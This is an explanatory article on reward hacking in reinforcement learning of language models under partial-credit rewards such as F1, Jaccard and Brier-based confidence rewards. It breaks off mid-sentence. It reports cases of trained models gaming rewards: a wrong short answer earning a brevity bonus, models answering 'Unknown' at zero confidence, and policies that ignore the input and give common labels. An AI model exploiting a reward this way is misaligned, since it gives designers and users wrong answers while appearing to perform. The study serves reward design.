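# Reward hacking under partial-credit rewards in language-task reinforcement learning

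## What partial-credit rewards are and why text environments use them

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs, whereas supervised training gives it correct outputs to learn from. In a language task, the scored output is text, such as an answer to a question or a list of topics for a news article. A partial-credit reward can give a score between zero and full marks when that text is partly right. If an article has three topics and the model names only one of them, an all-or-nothing reward gives 0, while a partial-credit reward might give a third or a half.

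Designers of training environments use partial-credit scores mainly because a model learns very little from a long run of zeros. But a score with many levels gives the model many ways to raise it, and some of them do not lead towards right answers. When a model learns one of those, researchers call it reward hacking.

### How a language model learns from a score

A round of training starts with an input, such as a question. The model being trained, called the policy because it is in effect a rule for turning inputs into outputs, writes an answer. A reward function, often a short program that compares the answer with a reference, gives the answer a numerical score. One such attempt, from input to final score, is called a rollout. The score is the only information the training algorithm gets about what the designer wants, and the algorithm uses it to adjust the model's weights so that high-scoring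 outputs become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A training run repeats this update hundreds or thousands of times.

A number needs something to stand against, since 0.6 is a fine score on a hard question and a poor one on an easy question. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets its yardstick by sampling several outputs for the same question (64 in the original work) and comparing them with one another. For rollout *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, the advantage is

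*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token (a word or word fragment) of the output receives this same advantage. A positive advantage makes the output more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. The full method also caps the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

Here are four invented groups of four rollouts each:

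| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.36 | +1.39, +0.28, −0.28, −1.39 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.40 | 0.28 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.007 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

In the first group, training reinforces the answer that scored 0.6, even though it is partly wrong, because it scored above the group average. The second group shows what an all-or-nothing reward produces on a question the model cannot yet answer. All four answers fail, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. The four rollouts take as much computing time as any others but teach the model nothing about the task. Four perfect answers have the same effect. The third row shows how partial credit might score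 the same four failures, with a higher score for the answer that came close than for the hopeless one, so that the model can learn from the difference.

The last row shows a drawback. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences, so a group whose best answer earned 0.02 changes the model as much as a group whose best answer earned 0.8. Even a trivial amount of credit becomes a full-strength signal if it is all that separates the rollouts. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called Dr. GRPO alongside the original. This variant subtracts the mean but skips the division, so small differences stay small.

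Groups with no spread in reward are common. In a GRPO run on MATH, a set of math problems, with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found no spread in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) explains that training does not fix the problem, because easy questions start to produce all-correct groups as the model improves, while the hardest ones stay all-wrong. In one of Verma's runs, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition math, the reward was exactly zero for about 70% of steps. Verma had drafted the order to stop the run before noticing that the remaining steps had a healthy mean reward of 0.48.

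Pass/fail scoring also discards information about near misses. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) used rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader checks separately. With pass/fail scoring, only 21 of 6,000 answers received a reward above zero. Answers with rubric scores of 0.88, 0.89 and 0.92 got the same zero as worthless ones. Two partial-credit versions of the reward gave 62.2% of answers a score above zero.

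### Grading a partly right answer

Suppose a news article has four true topics (*grain*, *wheat*, *trade* and *shipping*) and the model answers *grain*, *wheat* and *sugar*. Two of the model's three labels are correct, and five standard metrics give this answer quite different scores.

| Score | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the two sets are identical, otherwise 0 | the sets differ | 0 |
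| Precision | shared labels ÷ predicted labels | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Recall | shared labels ÷ true labels | 2/4 | 0.50 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals 2 × shared ÷ (predicted + true) | 4/7 | 0.57 |
| Jaccard index | shared labels ÷ labels that appear in either set | 2/5 | 0.40 |

Precision and recall are each easy to raise alone. A model can keep precision high by naming only the one label it is sure of, and it can reach a recall of 1 by naming every possible label. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one. If there are 100 possible labels and four are true, naming all 100 gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.04, for an ordinary average of 0.52 but an F1 of 0.08.

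The Jaccard index equals F1 ÷ (2 − F1), so for any single input with a known answer, both scores rank the possible predictions in the same order, but Jaccard gives partially correct answers less credit. When the model is unsure which labels are true, the prediction with the highest expected reward can differ between the two scores.

Token F1, a common reward for question answering, applies the same arithmetic to the answer and the reference by treating each as a collection of words. If the reference is "Abraham Lincoln" and the model writes "President Abraham Lincoln", the answer's three words include both words of the reference, so token F1 is 0.8 where exact match is 0. Partial credit seems fair there, but token F1 also gives 0.67 to "15.2 million dollars" when the reference is "12.5 million dollars", because two of the three words match even though the amount is wrong.

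### Does partial credit produce better models?

In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about long past conversations. Their single graphics processor had room for groups of only four rollouts. With exact match as the reward, almost no rollout matched the reference answer, so the model received no signal. Training worked once they switched to token F1 plus a small bonus for correct formatting, though the gains were slight. On one of the two benchmarks, average F1 rose from 0.119 without reinforcement learning to 0.131 in the best configuration. They note that groups of about 128 would probably contain a few exact matches, so partial credit partly made up for limited hardware.

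Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*. They trained a model of 0.8 billion parameters to answer multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia, and varied only the reward and the random seed between runs. The three rewards were exact match, token F1, and token F1 with a floor of 0.1 for a properly formatted answer that shared no words with the reference. Each had three seeds. After at most 180 steps, the most that all nine runs completed, the model trained on exact match averaged 0.271 on seven benchmarks, against 0.305 for token F1 and 0.307 for token F1 with the floor. The exact-match model scored lowest at every seed, even though the benchmarks also measured exact match.

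That evidence is only suggestive. If the reward made no difference, a given reward would come last all three times with probability 1/27, about 0.037, and the probability that any one of the rewards would do so is 0.111. Jayadas and colleagues also used the same benchmarks to choose each run's best checkpoint and to report results. One exact-match run rose from 0.249 to 0.318 when training continued to 310 steps, so the sparse reward may just start slowly.

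They also did not log the spread of rewards within groups, so the explanation from equal scores remains a hypothesis. Their data suggest a more specific explanation, that partial credit may have helped partly by teaching the model to give an answer at all. On the multi-step benchmarks, 22.8% of attempts by the exact-match models never reached an answer, compared with 12.7% with token F1 and 5.0% with the floor. Exact match gives a finished wrong answer the same zero as an unfinished one, so the model has little reason to finish. Yet among attempts that finished after two searches, the most productive number for every reward, the exact-match models were the most accurate.

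*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) found almost no overall difference between token F1 and exact match as rewards. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 48.2 over five benchmarks with token F1 and 48.0 with exact match. Token F1 helped on factual questions (from 21.1 to 22.9 on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions) but hurt on school mathematics and finance, where one wrong digit makes an answer wrong even if the rest matches. The experiment used PPO, an older algorithm that compares rewards with the predictions of a second, learned model rather than with a group. Equal scores within a group therefore do not cancel the training signal as they do under GRPO, which may partly explain why the graded reward added less.

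Dynamic sampling, which Verma describes, is another way to deal with silent groups. The trainer discards every group with equal rewards and draws new questions until the batch is full. This leaves the reward unchanged but requires generating more answers. It would be impractical in the heart-medicine case, where only 21 of 6,000 answers passed. The argument for partial credit is strongest in cases like this one, where full success is very rare and the near misses are close to correct.

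### NLPGym and the first text environments

The practice of rewarding language models with F1 scores predates GRPO and began for a different reason. Ramamurthy, Sifa and Bauckhage (2020) released *NLPGym*, a toolkit of text environments that used the programming interface of OpenAI Gym, then a common way to package games and robot simulations for reinforcement learning. Standard language tasks lacked the shared test-beds that games researchers already had. Ramamurthy et al. argued that one attraction of reinforcement learning was that it could train a model directly on the scores people already used to judge such systems, including F1. Supervised training cannot easily do this because F1 jumps when a label flips, which leaves the training algorithm no smooth slope to follow.

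NLPGym has three environments. In sequence tagging, the policy reads a sentence from left to right and gives each word a tag, such as a part of speech or a type of name. The reward is the F1 score between the predicted and true tags. In multi-label classification, the policy reads a text and inserts labels one at a time until it chooses to stop, and the reward is again F1. Both environments can give the reward at the end or spread it over the steps. In question answering, the policy sees the options of a multiple-choice question one after another, and at each it either answers or moves on. The reward is 1 for the correct option and 0 for any other, since there is no obvious way to give a multiple-choice answer partial credit.

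The policies were tiny by later standards, with two hidden layers and ready-made word vectors as input. The best ones reached F1 scores of 0.93 on a named-entity dataset and 0.76 on Reuters news topics. Question answering was poor, with best accuracies of 0.49 and 0.35 on the two datasets. Ramamurthy and colleagues attribute this to weak text representations and memorised training questions, so the gap between question answering and the other tasks is not evidence about how F1 rewards compare with 0-or-1 rewards.

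They also printed sample predictions with their rewards. One Reuters story, about a unit of the company Nerco buying a share in an oil and gas field, has the true topics *acq* (acquisitions), *crude* and *nat-gas*. The policy answered only *crude*, so precision was 1, recall was 1/3, and the reward was 0.5. The Jaccard index would have given 0.33 and exact match 0. On a physics abstract, a policy named two of the three subject labels and earned 0.8. On a story about Portuguese consumer prices, whose label was *cpi*, the answer *money-supply* earned 0. F1 over label sets gives no credit for near misses, so *money-supply* scored no better than an unrelated label such as *cocoa* would have.

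The reward is 0.5 whether the policy partly understood the story or only learned that answering *crude* tends to earn reward.

### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the training reward but does not serve the designer's intended goal, or harms it. The reward is a proxy for that goal that the designer can compute.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal version. Write *J*(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π earns and *J*\*(π) for its average true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

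*J*(π) < *J*(π′) and *J*\*(π) > *J*\*(π′)

The proxy and the true reward rank the two policies in opposite order. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the latter. If the proxy rewards the attic and bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal, so leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless.

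F1 and exact match form a hackable pair, and the Reuters task makes this easy to see. Take articles with three topics each. Policy A gets the complete list right on 40% of them and everything wrong on the rest, so it averages 0.4 on both scores. Policy B names exactly one correct topic every time. It averages 0.5 on F1 and 0 on exact match. If the goal is complete lists, F1 prefers the wrong policy. (If the goal is an archive where every article turns up under at least one sensible heading, F1 has it right and exact match is the bad proxy.)

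This proves little by itself. Skalse and colleagues show that every pair of rewards is hackable when all policies that choose at random among actions are allowed, unless one reward is constant or both rank all policies identically. Practically any usable score for text is therefore hackable. They add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because a bad policy may exist without training ever reaching it. Their definition is also symmetric, so it counts excellent policies that the proxy undervalues, which is a lesser worry.

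*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a later, less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. For a language model, the natural reference is the model before reinforcement learning, so such a proxy is hackable if maximising it would leave the designer worse off than skipping reinforcement learning.

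Real runs do not always fit either formula neatly. In one of Verma's runs, a search agent's F1 reward stayed at 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Skalse's definition requires the proxy reward to rise, which it did not do here, but anyone watching only the reward would have missed the drop in accuracy.

Not every imperfect answer that earns credit is a hack, and three cases need to be distinguished. The first is genuine partial success. For example, a policy's answer on the Nerco story identifies the oil business but misses the acquisition and the gas. It earns 0.5 for being partly correct, as the designer intended.

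Another is a best guess under uncertainty. Suppose the story breaks off after its first line, and the policy gives the labels with the highest expected score. That is rational if it has to answer, but whether it serves the designer's goal depends on how much a wrong label would harm the user. A guess is fine for sorting an archive. For medical codes a blank might be better, and a reward that favors guessing then penalizes errors too little.

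Exploiting a flaw in the scorer is different again, because the credit comes from a feature of the scoring rule that has nothing to do with solving the task. Li and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct mathematics and, separately, for answers under 200 tokens, and added the two rewards. Asked for the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21, the trained model wrote an eight-token answer, 1. The correct answer is 4, but the model still received the reward for brevity.

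A single output rarely shows which of these is at work, since all three can produce the same words. Changing the input reveals more. A policy that partly understands will drop *crude* when the story is about wheat, and a policy that was guessing will revise its guess when it gets the rest of the article. The eight-token answer does not depend on the question. A policy that says *crude* about every article is harder to classify. That may be the best guess available to a model that cannot read the text, but a model that can read it is failing to do the task. The reward for any single article is the same in both cases.

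## Which answers earn the most under exact match, F1 and Jaccard

F1 and the Jaccard index rank answers identically when the true labels are known, but a model in training usually assigns some probability to several possible label sets. It can therefore raise only its expected reward, which is the average over those sets, weighted by their probabilities.

Each article's labels are fixed, but the model cannot tell some articles apart, and a label's probability is the fraction of those articles that have it. If half of them are about wheat and half are about corn, *wheat* and *corn* each have probability 0.5.

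### One true label and several candidates

If exactly one of *n* equally likely labels is true and the model names *k* of them, its answer contains the true label with probability *k*/*n*.

| Score | Reward if the list contains the true label | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if *k* = 1, otherwise 0 | 1/*n* if *k* = 1, otherwise 0 |
| Jaccard index | 1/*k* | 1/*n* for every *k* |
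| F1 | 2/(*k* + 1) | 2*k*/(*n*(*k* + 1)) |
| Recall | 1 | *k*/*n* |

With two equally likely candidates, *wheat* alone earns 0.5 on average under all four scores. Naming both earns 0 under exact match, 0.5 under Jaccard, 0.67 under F1 and 1 under recall. Naming both does better under F1 because the second label doubles the chance of a match but reduces the reward for a match by only a third. With ten candidates, the expected F1 rises from 0.10 for one label to 0.18 for all ten, and it always stays below twice the one-label score.

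Exact match removes the incentive to list several answers, but not the incentive to guess. A blind guess among *n* labels earns 1/*n* on average, while a blank or an "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always at least as good. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) criticizes benchmarks for this. Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH, for example, grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

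### The Tversky index

The Tversky index makes the price of a wrong label adjustable. Write TP for the number of true labels the model named, FP for the wrong labels it named and FN for the true labels it left out. The score is

TP / (TP + *a*·FP + *b*·FN)

The Tversky index equals the Jaccard index when *a* = *b* = 1, F1 when *a* = *b* = ½, recall when *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and precision when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a GRPO reward for labelling harmful videos.

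In the example with one true label, a list of *k* labels that contains it has TP = 1, FP = *k* − 1 and FN = 0. Its expected reward is therefore

*k* / (*n*(1 + *a*(*k* − 1)))

This rises with *k* when *a* is below 1, stays at 1/*n* when *a* equals 1 and falls when *a* is above 1. For two candidates, naming both earns 1/(1 + *a*), against 0.5 for naming one:

| *a* | 0 (recall) | 0.5 (F1) | 1 (Jaccard) | 2 | 5 |
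|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward for naming both | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The weight *b* has no effect when there is only one true label, because a list that contains that label omits nothing and a list that misses it scores zero.

The best answer can change when labels can be true together. Suppose *grain* is certainly true and *wheat* is also true with probability *q*. Naming *grain* alone has an expected score of (1 − *q*) + *q*/(1 + *b*), and naming both has an expected score of (1 − *q*)/(1 + *a*) + *q*. If *a* and *b* are equal, as they are for F1, Jaccard and exact match, adding *wheat* raises the expected score exactly when *q* is above ½, which seems a sensible rule. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the threshold rises to 0.57. So F1 favors long lists when labels are mutually exclusive and the model is unsure even of its first choice, but it does not reward every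 doubtful addition.

Some researchers want a score to reward lists of candidates. Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, want a classifier to return several candidates when it is uncertain, as a doctor might want a short list of possible diseases. In their example, ten of a hundred classes have probability 0.1 each. Precision, which equals Jaccard when only one label is true and the list contains it, gives an expected score of 0.1 to both a single guess and the list of ten, even though the list is certain to contain the answer. They call such a score pointless for their purpose. They prove that if a list of *s* labels containing the true one scores less than 1/*s* for every *s* above 1, the best answer is always a single label. In Tversky terms, a score that favors lists under uncertainty needs *a* below 1.

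A designer who wants an archive with clean topic labels needs the opposite. The reward is calculated the same way for both designers, so whether a long list counts as reward hacking depends on what the list is for.

### When one candidate is likelier

Suppose two rival labels have probabilities *p* and *q*, with *p* the larger. Under F1, naming only the more likely label earns *p* and naming both earns ⅔(*p* + *q*), so naming both is better when *q* is more than half of *p*. Under Jaccard, naming both earns ½(*p* + *q*), which can never exceed *p*, so naming only the more likely label is best. For the Tversky index in general, the second label is worth adding when *q* > *a*·*p*, so the weight *a* is the threshold that the ratio *q*/*p* must exceed.

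If the correct label is *wheat* with probability 0.6 and *corn* with probability 0.4, the expected F1 is 0.60 for answering *wheat* and 0.67 for giving both labels. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, answering *wheat* alone has the higher expected F1, at 0.70 compared with 0.67.

Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013), in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers*, give the rule for longer lists, which they credit to del Coz and colleagues (2009). Sort the labels by probability and keep adding them until

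*p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ ≥ (*k* + 1)·*p*ₖ₊₁

Since the expected F1 of the first *k* labels is 2(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ)/(*k* + 1), the rule amounts to adding the next label if its probability is more than half of the expected F1 so far. Here is how it works out for four rivals with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Labels named | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected F1 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
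| Expected Jaccard | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Expected exact match | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third label fails the test because 0.2 is less than half of 0.47.

Standard GRPO does not quite maximise expected reward. Suppose an article's correct label is *wheat* with probability 0.6 and *corn* with probability 0.4, and some rollouts in a group answer *wheat* while the rest name both. F1 gives the two answers 1 and 0.67 on a wheat article, and 0 and 0.67 on a corn article. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of these gaps, so only which answer scored higher matters, and *wheat* scores higher on 60% of the articles. Such groups push the model towards the single label even though the pair has the higher expected F1.

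The pair regains the highest average advantage once enough rollouts answer *corn*. When the three answers are equally common, the average advantage is 0.27 for the pair, 0.11 for *wheat* and −0.37 for *corn*. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, follows expected reward in both cases. The derivations in this section therefore show which answer a reward favors, but a particular training run may move toward a different answer first or never reach the favored one.

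### Policies that never read the input

A policy that gives every article the same answer faces the same calculation, with the whole dataset in place of one ambiguous article. Suppose the true set is {A} for half the articles, {A, B} for 20% and {C} for 30%. Always answering {A} earns full marks on the first kind, partial marks on the second and nothing on the third. Its average Jaccard reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.60. These are the averages for the main constant answers:

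| Constant answer | Exact match | Jaccard | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| {A, C} | 0 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| {A, B} | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| {A, B, C} | 0 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| {C} | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

{A} is the best constant answer under every score, but under F1 it ties with {A, C}. If the share of {C} articles were slightly larger, {A, C} would be the best constant answer under F1, even though no article in the data has both labels.

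Compare a policy that does read. Say it gets the complete set right on 55% of articles and everything wrong on the rest, so that it averages 0.55 on all three scores. Exact match ranks it above the constant policy, and both partial-credit scores rank it below. A model at that stage of learning could raise its reward by giving up on the text. Exact match sets a lower bar but still sets one, since a reader who is right on 45% of articles loses to the constant policy there too. (Whether trained models really drift to common labels is the subject of the next section.)

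### F1 over a whole collection

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, studied a related case, in which a classifier decides which documents in a batch should get a certain label and is scored by F1 over the whole batch. They proved that if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, it should apply the label wherever the probability is at least half of the best F1 it can achieve. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, that threshold never exceeds 0.5. A weaker classifier has a lower best F1, so it should apply the label at lower probabilities.

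In the extreme case, the classifier has no information about which documents should carry a label. Suppose a share *s* of *N* documents should carry it, and the classifier applies it to *c* documents at random. On average, *cs* of these labels are correct, so the expected F1 is about 2*cs*/(*Ns* + *c*). This always rises with *c*, so the best policy is to label every document. That earns an F1 of 2*s*/(1 + *s*), which is 0.67 if half the documents should carry the label and 0.18 if a tenth should.

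Lipton and colleagues found that maximising macro F1 made a real system overuse rare labels. The system assigned medical subject headings to research articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms, with thresholds chosen to maximise macro F1, which computes F1 separately for each label and averages the results. It tagged more than a third of the test articles with "Platypus". The best achievable F1 for that heading was about 0.0005, so its threshold was about 0.0002, and almost any article could clear it. "Penicillanic Acid" and "Phosphinic Acids" were also overused. Micro F1, which pools the decisions about all labels before computing a single score, did not cause this problem, because under it a useless classifier for a rare label does best by never applying the label.

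The platypus problem does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because GRPO needs a score for each answer. For this reason, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, train on the F1 of each answer, although they report micro F1 over their whole test set. Under a per-answer reward, if a list's expected F1 is 0.6, a heading needs a probability of roughly 0.3 to be worth adding, so one with a probability of one in a thousand would lower the expected reward. The sliding threshold does carry over, since the probability a label needs still falls with the model's expected F1. If that is only 0.2, adding labels with a one-in-ten chance of being right starts to raise the expected reward.

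### Every score has its own best answer

When an article can have several labels, each possible answer is a set of labels, and Waegeman and colleagues work out which set is best in expectation under each measure. The single most probable set has the highest expected exact match. The set of all labels that are more likely true than false has the lowest expected Hamming loss, which counts wrong decisions label by label. Finding the best set for F1 takes more information than either, because the value of including a label depends on how many others are true alongside it. Researchers generally believe that there is no efficient exact method for finding the best set under Jaccard.

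The best answer under exact match can be very different from the best answer under F1 or Jaccard. Suppose the true set is {X} with probability 0.2. Otherwise it is one of eight ten-label lists, each with probability 0.1, which share nine labels and differ in the last. The most probable set is {X}, so a model trained on exact match should answer X, which earns an average of 0.2 under every score. Naming the nine shared labels earns an average of 0.76 under F1 and 0.72 under Jaccard, but nothing under exact match. Most people would prefer the nine labels, so the partial-credit scores are better proxies here.

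Waegeman and colleagues calculated how far the answer that is best under exact match can fall short of the best expected F1. The largest possible gap is 0.49 with three labels in the vocabulary and 0.87 with ten, and it approaches 1 as the vocabulary grows. These are worst cases over all possible distributions, so the gap will rarely be that large on real data.

They also show that choosing the most probable labels is not always optimal for F1, wherever the cutoff is set. In one of their examples, a label has probability 0.39 and is the only correct label whenever it is correct. Another has probability 0.40 but appears only in two long lists of correct labels. The best answer is the first label, because naming one item from a long list earns very little.

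### Articles with no true label

Some articles have no label. If the model also names none, F1 and Jaccard both become zero divided by zero, so someone has to choose a value. Waegeman and colleagues set it to 1 for F1 and, in a footnote, to 0 for Jaccard. This choice can change which answer is best.

One of their examples can be applied to the crop labels. Half the articles have no label, 20% are {*grain*, *wheat*}, 20% are {*grain*, *corn*} and 10% are {*grain*, *rice*}, and the model cannot tell the articles apart. If a blank answer scores 1 on an unlabelled article, the model's best answer is a blank, with an expected F1 of 0.5. If it scores 0, the best answer is {*grain*, *wheat*, *corn*}, with an expected F1 of 0.36, even though no article has three labels.

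The zero convention also means that half the training data, the articles without labels, provides no training signal. Every answer to such an article earns 0, so all answers in a GRPO group get the same reward and the model never learns to assign no labels. Wang and colleagues give zero to any answer without a valid medical code, which is harmless as long as every hospital note has at least one code.

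Counting a blank as a match also has a drawback, because a policy that leaves every answer blank then earns the share of articles without labels. Yang and colleagues report a result that looks like this effect, though in evaluation and not in training. They tested GuardReasoner-VL, a safety model for text and images, on 820 videos, of which 170 (20.7%) were safe. It scored 19.9 out of 100 on Jaccard but 1.2 on micro F1. On a second collection, where 37.5% of the videos were safe, it scored 35.3 on Jaccard and 3.1 on micro F1. A model that flags almost nothing would get about these scores if the scorer treats two blanks as a perfect match.

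An explicit *none* label avoids the division by zero but can be exploited in another way. If *none* and *grain* are equally likely, the contradictory answer "*none*, *grain*" earns an F1 of 0.67, like any other pair of competing labels, unless the scorer rejects it.

### Rewards for honest probabilities

All the scores so far ask the model to commit to an answer, and none asks how sure it is. A proper scoring rule does. It is a way of scoring a stated probability such that the best expected score comes from stating the true one. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). If the true probability is *p* and the model states *q*, the expected penalty is

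*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

The slope of the expected penalty with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the expected penalty is smallest at *q* = *p*. If the penalty were the distance between *q* and the outcome, rather than the square of that distance, the best *q* would always be 0 or 1, whichever is closer to *p*.

A 0-or-1 reward does not train a model to give calibrated probabilities. Suppose 70% of the articles that look alike are about wheat and the rest are about corn, and the model answers *wheat* with probability *x*. Its expected reward is 0.7*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 1. *SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to choose among fixed options, avoids this by subtracting the model's probability for the chosen option from the reward. The more confident the model was in its answer, the less reward it gets if the answer is correct and the larger the penalty if it is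 wrong. In the example, training stops increasing *x* once it reaches 0.7. In general, the average update follows the gradient of half the Brier score.

*SanSi* compared this reward with supervised training over three random seeds. Accuracy was about the same, at 71.6% to 71.7% with the reward and 71.3% to 72.6% with supervised training. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was lower with the reward at every seed: 0.093 against 0.099, 0.071 against 0.100, and 0.064 against 0.079. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) instead uses supervised training on the scoring rule itself, because this reaches the same optimum without sampling noise when the correct option is known.

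A language model that reasons at length before answering cannot easily compute a probability for every possible answer, but it can state its confidence in the one it gives. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, then subtract the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer that is right with probability *p* earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

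A 7-billion-parameter model trained on questions with some of the relevant paragraphs removed had a calibration error of 0.37 when rewarded for correctness alone and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other datasets, the correctness-only model had a calibration error of 0.46, compared with 0.40 for the model before any reinforcement learning and 0.21 for the model trained with the new reward.

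The balance between the two parts is delicate. If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest answer earns *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below ½. A model that expects to be wrong can do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0, for a reward of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model, again with paragraphs missing from the questions:

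| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Some models trained on such faulty rewards ended up answering "Unknown" with confidence 0. The doubled penalty also drove accuracy to almost zero on one set of math problems but barely changed it on another, where accuracy stayed at 0.32 even on the hard questions. The theory predicts that models would give up on the second set too, so evidently a model may not learn to exploit a faulty reward within a training run, even when it has an incentive to.

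Another way to discourage guessing is to reward the model for saying "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" earns *r*, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *r*. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on math problems this way and found that moderate values of *r* cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. A designer can also give "I don't know" 0 and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile above a confidence of *t*; at *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

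Tan and colleagues relate these penalties to the confidence rewards by treating a stated confidence *c* as an agreement to answer every quiz whose threshold *t* is below *c*, then adding up the results with a weight for each threshold. With the weight 2(1 − *t*), a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² and a wrong one earns −*c*², which is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use. A designer who knows which confidence levels matter can give those thresholds more weight.

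Tan and colleagues assume that each answer is entirely right or entirely wrong, and leave partial credit to future work. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) come closer to the label-list problem in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. Their model gives a set of answers, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty. Counting correct answers would reward ever longer lists, as recall does, so they fix the number of answers in advance, at three for medical diagnosis.

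On that task, the trained model had a correct-answer score of 0.77, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer and a confidence level. It also used fewer tokens on average (510 compared with 1,378), but the first diagnosis it listed was correct less often (0.43 compared with 0.55).

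## Predicting the most frequent labels

A model that has not learned to read its input well can often raise its reward by giving the most common answer more often. In at least one published run, a model did this and got more answers right but became worse at identifying the rare label. Other models with similar scores had just learned little.

### How the common answer takes over

Suppose a model has to predict from a discharge note whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital, and 22% of patients are readmitted. GRPO samples eight answers per note. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, and a wrong answer gets 0.

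At first the model hardly distinguishes between notes, so it gives each answer with about the same probability on every note. If *k* of the eight rollouts are correct, their advantages add up to √(*k*(8 − *k*)). This total is the same whether six rollouts are correct or two, so each note pushes the model about equally hard towards its correct answer. Out of 100 notes, 78 push towards "not readmitted" and 22 towards "readmitted".

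The same weights produce the answers to all 100 notes, so these pushes partly cancel, leaving a net push of 56 notes towards "not readmitted". This raises the probability of that answer on every note, including those of patients who will be readmitted.

At the same time, the model could be learning to read the notes. Suppose they contain a clue that points to the right answer for 60% of patients, both among those who return and among those who don't. Then 60 notes in 100 strengthen the model's use of the clue and 40 weaken it, for a net push of only 20. A clue that was right for 95% of patients would get a net push of 90, which is stronger than the push toward the common answer. In this simplified picture, the break-even point is 78%, so a clue has to be right more often than the common answer is.

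As "not readmitted" becomes more probable, more and more groups contain eight identical answers:

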